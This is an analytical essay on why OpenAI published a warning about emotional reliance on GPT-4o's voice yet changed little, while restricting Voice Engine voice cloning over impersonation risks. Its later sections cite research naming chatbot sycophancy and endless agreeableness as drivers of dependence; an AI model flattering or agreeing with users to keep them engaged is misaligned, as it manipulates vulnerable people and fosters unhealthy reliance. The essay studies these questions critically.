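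*What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, found similar gaps in about 32,000 model cards. Developers attach these documents, which are usually shorter than system cards, to models they share online. The sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were the least likely to be filled in. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads tended to rise afterwards. This suggests that a card can affect whether people adopt a model, but it doesn't show that writing one leads a developer to change the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores large AI companies on what they disclose, found them especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what effects the models have, though OpenAI was more open when it published its studies of emotional use.

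Fung and colleagues add that disclosure suits a problem only if it is acceptable for some people to end up safer than others. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it, because labels would have left some children exposed. A warning about emotional reliance is similarly unlikely to make the people most at risk stop using the voice, because they are probably the ones who enjoy it most. If the danger is serious, protecting them requires a change to the product.

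### Voice Engine, a risk OpenAI did act on

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI handled another voice risk very differently. Its Voice Engine model, first developed in late 2022, can imitate a person from a 15-second recording. OpenAI used the model with the voices of professional actors for ChatGPT's original voice mode, but it did not let customers supply a recording of someone else.

OpenAI published *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* on 29 March 2024. It warned of the risk of imitating people's voices, especially in an election year, and announced that OpenAI would preview its voice-imitation tool but not release it widely. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had planned to accept up to 100 developers but had shared the tool with only about 10. A spokesperson said the company had scaled back the release after feedback from policymakers, industry experts,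 educators and creative workers.

OpenAI gave a reason for scaling back the release of Voice Engine, but the published warning didn't cause that decision, because OpenAI had already scaled back when it published the post. According to *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), OpenAI had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since summer 2023. People with some influence over the company therefore learned of the risk while they could still affect the launch. The GPT-4o system card mentions no similar consultation about emotional reliance, and OpenAI published its warning after the first customers had received Advanced Voice Mode.

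OpenAI also said that any wide release of voice cloning should include a check that the original speaker had knowingly provided their voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. The reliance warning set no comparable conditions, so outsiders could not use it to argue that OpenAI had expanded Advanced Voice Mode too soon by its own standards.

OpenAI's caution about voice cloning carried over to Advanced Voice Mode. In June 2024, the company wrote that it would restrict GPT-4o to preset voices, "consistent with our cautious approach to releasing Voice Engine". A risk that OpenAI had already described in public therefore did shape the product two months before the system card came out, but that risk was cloning, not emotional reliance.

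### What became of voice cloning

OpenAI has since relaxed the restriction without removing it. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to what OpenAI now calls Custom Voices, but only for "eligible customers". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* still directed developers to the sales team to ask whether they qualified. OpenAI's current developer guide requires a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent phrase, and the voice must match the one in the sample. OpenAI has thus adopted a version of its first condition, but the guide doesn't mention a list of protected voices.

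OpenAI may soon retire Voice Engine. Six Colors' *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (2026) reports that OpenAI told customers it would shut off its older text-to-speech models on 6 January 2027. Voice Engine powered the original text-to-speech service, so it probably powers at least some of those models.

Developers still need permission to clone a particular person's voice, but all customers of OpenAI's developer platform can now create a new voice for GPT-Live by describing it in words. OpenAI's guide forbids imitating real people and creating children's voices, and it requires developers to tell listeners that the speech comes from AI. OpenAI's sample descriptions include the words "warm" and "reassuring". The rules about voice creation don't mention attachment, though OpenAI's general usage policies also apply.

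### Why the two risks got different treatment

Impersonation had already caused a public scandal. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of New Hampshire voters had received calls from a fake Joe Biden shortly before the state's presidential primary, and that the authorities were investigating. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that the US telecommunications regulator made AI-generated voices in automated calls of this kind illegal in February 2024.

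| | Impersonation through Voice Engine | Emotional reliance on GPT-4o's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of harm | Fraud and deception, with a recent example | Gradual, and mixed with possible benefits for lonely people |
| Ease of measurement | Compare the copy with the original and check for consent | Follow users for weeks or longer |
| Identifiable victim | The person copied and the people deceived | A user who may be enjoying the conversations |
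| Legal exposure | A new ban on AI voices in automated calls, and possible claims by the people copied | Product-liability claims that no court had yet tested against OpenAI |
| Commercial cost of acting | Delaying an optional tool for developers | Making a major new feature less appealing |

In every row of the table, OpenAI had more reason to act on impersonation than on emotional reliance. That makes the difference in treatment easy to understand, but it is impossible to tell from these two cases which reason mattered most.

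OpenAI blocked erotic speech even though that harm, like emotional reliance, had no published measurement or obvious victim. But as with voice cloning, OpenAI could remove erotic speech and still sell a lively talking assistant. Whether the company acts on a published risk therefore seems most likely to depend on the commercial cost and on how easily it can isolate the risky part, though a few decisions by one company are not much to generalise from.

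When OpenAI withheld voice cloning, it left the business to startups but did not keep the technology off the market, because they were already selling it in March 2024. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google now clones a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check. But OpenAI could still sell preset voices while it withheld cloning. Without its humanlike quality, Advanced Voice Mode would have differed little from the voice mode OpenAI already offered.

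### The warning as cover

The most suspicious view is that OpenAI had already decided to release Advanced Voice Mode and published the warning to look responsible. This is a reconstruction, since none of the critics discussed so far makes the argument in full. The Raine family comes closest by alleging that OpenAI set the May launch date first and shortened the safety tests to meet it.

The argument rests on how little OpenAI had to do because of the warning. The company named no finding that would stop the wide release, but it could still gain a reputation for candour and a document to cite later. Weil and colleagues describe a similar practice in environmental reporting, greenwashing, in which a firm appears to improve while changing very little.

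The best objection is that the warning gave OpenAI little protection. A company that wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to quote a tester saying goodbye to its product, because journalists were almost certain to repeat the quote. The warning also gave future opponents written proof that OpenAI had foreseen the problem. The company then helped run an experiment that might have confirmed its fears.

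The view is more convincing about the decision to launch than about the motive for the warning. By August, OpenAI had probably decided to release the voice, since customers were already using it. But the warning may have been written sincerely by people who had no authority over the launch.

### Publishing the risk and studying it in use

OpenAI holds that some risks become clear only when people use a product, so a developer should release it in stages, report what remains unknown and learn as it goes. The company calls this iterative deployment, a term it used for Voice Engine in June 2024. In the GPT-4o card, it wrote that more diverse users and further studies would help it define emotional reliance.

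There is a serious argument for publishing a risk before it is certain, especially when the harm may take months to appear. A company that waits for certainty leaves outside researchers with nothing to investigate. Publishing early also lets others disagree. If OpenAI had said nothing about the testers' remarks, users would have been no safer, and Ur and others would have had less to criticise.

The best objection is that iterative deployment requires the developer to learn something before each expansion. OpenAI followed that pattern fairly closely with Voice Engine, starting with about ten developers, setting conditions and widening access gradually over more than two years. But it took Advanced Voice Mode from limited to wide release in eight weeks, and its research with MIT came too late to inform that step.

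OpenAI could reply that the two tools carried different dangers. A scammer can use a cloned voice to defraud someone in an afternoon, while attachment builds slowly enough for a company to notice and respond. That difference is a fair reason to start with more people, but slow harm also takes longer to detect, so it calls for longer waits between stages. The need for longer waits seems a decisive objection to the September release as an example of iterative deployment, though not to the method itself.

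### Too little evidence to change the voice

Others might argue that OpenAI was right to leave the voice unchanged because it had almost no evidence in 2024. This argument is also a reconstruction, although the employees who doubted OpenAI's 2025 study reasoned similarly.

On this view, a few ambiguous remarks could not justify making a product worse for everyone. A colder voice also has drawbacks, especially for people who rely on speech. Six Colors mentions that Listen Later, an app that reads saved articles aloud in OpenAI's voices, has many visually impaired users. They may spend hours a day listening to a synthetic voice and have good reason to want a pleasant one. The later trial also did not find that OpenAI's more distant voice made people less dependent, so redesigning the voice in 2024 might have achieved nothing.

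The best objection is that the evidence a company needs should depend on what it plans to do. Delaying memory by a few months or offering break reminders would have needed much less evidence than making the voice permanently flat. OpenAI also had more control than anyone else over what evidence existed, since it had the model, the users and the recordings.

OpenAI can be excused for keeping the voice warm in 2024 because the evidence was limited. But the company should have had more evidence by the time it expanded the feature, and it should not have treated the choice as one between a warm voice and a cold one.

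### Voice, hours and agreeableness

A fourth view is that OpenAI warned about the wrong feature. People can grow dependent on a chatbot they only type to, perhaps because they spend long hours with something that is always available and always agrees. Several researchers hold parts of this view.

*Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2025 workshop where thirteen researchers listed the features that make people rely on AI emotionally, including instant replies, a non-judgmental tone and constant niceness. The researchers identified only a few features as clear risks, notably sycophancy and anthropomorphism, and disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted developers to limit these traits, while others thought users should decide whether to talk to an emotionally responsive system.

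Cheong and colleagues argue that a chatbot's endless patience is a problem. Friends get tired, take offence or tell people that they are overreacting, and dealing with this teaches people to consider others. A chatbot does none of this, so someone used to its company may become less tolerant of ordinary friction. OpenAI had made a similar prediction about users who interrupt the voice at will, but Cheong and colleagues' argument applies equally to text. The argument is speculative, because the workshop collected opinions from a small group and did not measure whether anyone's friendships had suffered.

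The group also differed from OpenAI on memory. Participants wanted to keep larger context windows, which let a model take in more of a conversation at once, because they thought these made it more reliable without necessarily making it more manipulative. In the system card, OpenAI had linked longer context and remembering details to dependence. People who agree that emotional reliance is a problem can therefore disagree about which features cause it, and this makes it harder for outsiders to demand a particular change.

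The best objection is that an engaging voice may itself lead people to talk for longer, as the trial suggested, so voice and heavy use are not really rival explanations. Agreeableness may also be more powerful aloud, since a sympathetic tone can flatter a person without any false compliments. OpenAI also mentioned memory in its warning, so its concern was not limited to sound.

People may also become attached to the sound of a voice alone. When OpenAI announced the end of its older text-to-speech models, the developer of Listen Later was upset, partly on behalf of customers who had spent years with a chosen voice. Jason Snell, who wrote the Six Colors article, thinks their brains had formed connections to its sound and rhythm. These voices only read articles aloud, so they can't agree with listeners, remember what they say or ask them questions. Snell quotes no customers and offers no figures,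 and missing a familiar narrator is much milder than depending on a companion. Still, if he is right, OpenAI had some reason to single out the voice, even though hours of use and an agreeable manner probably matter more.
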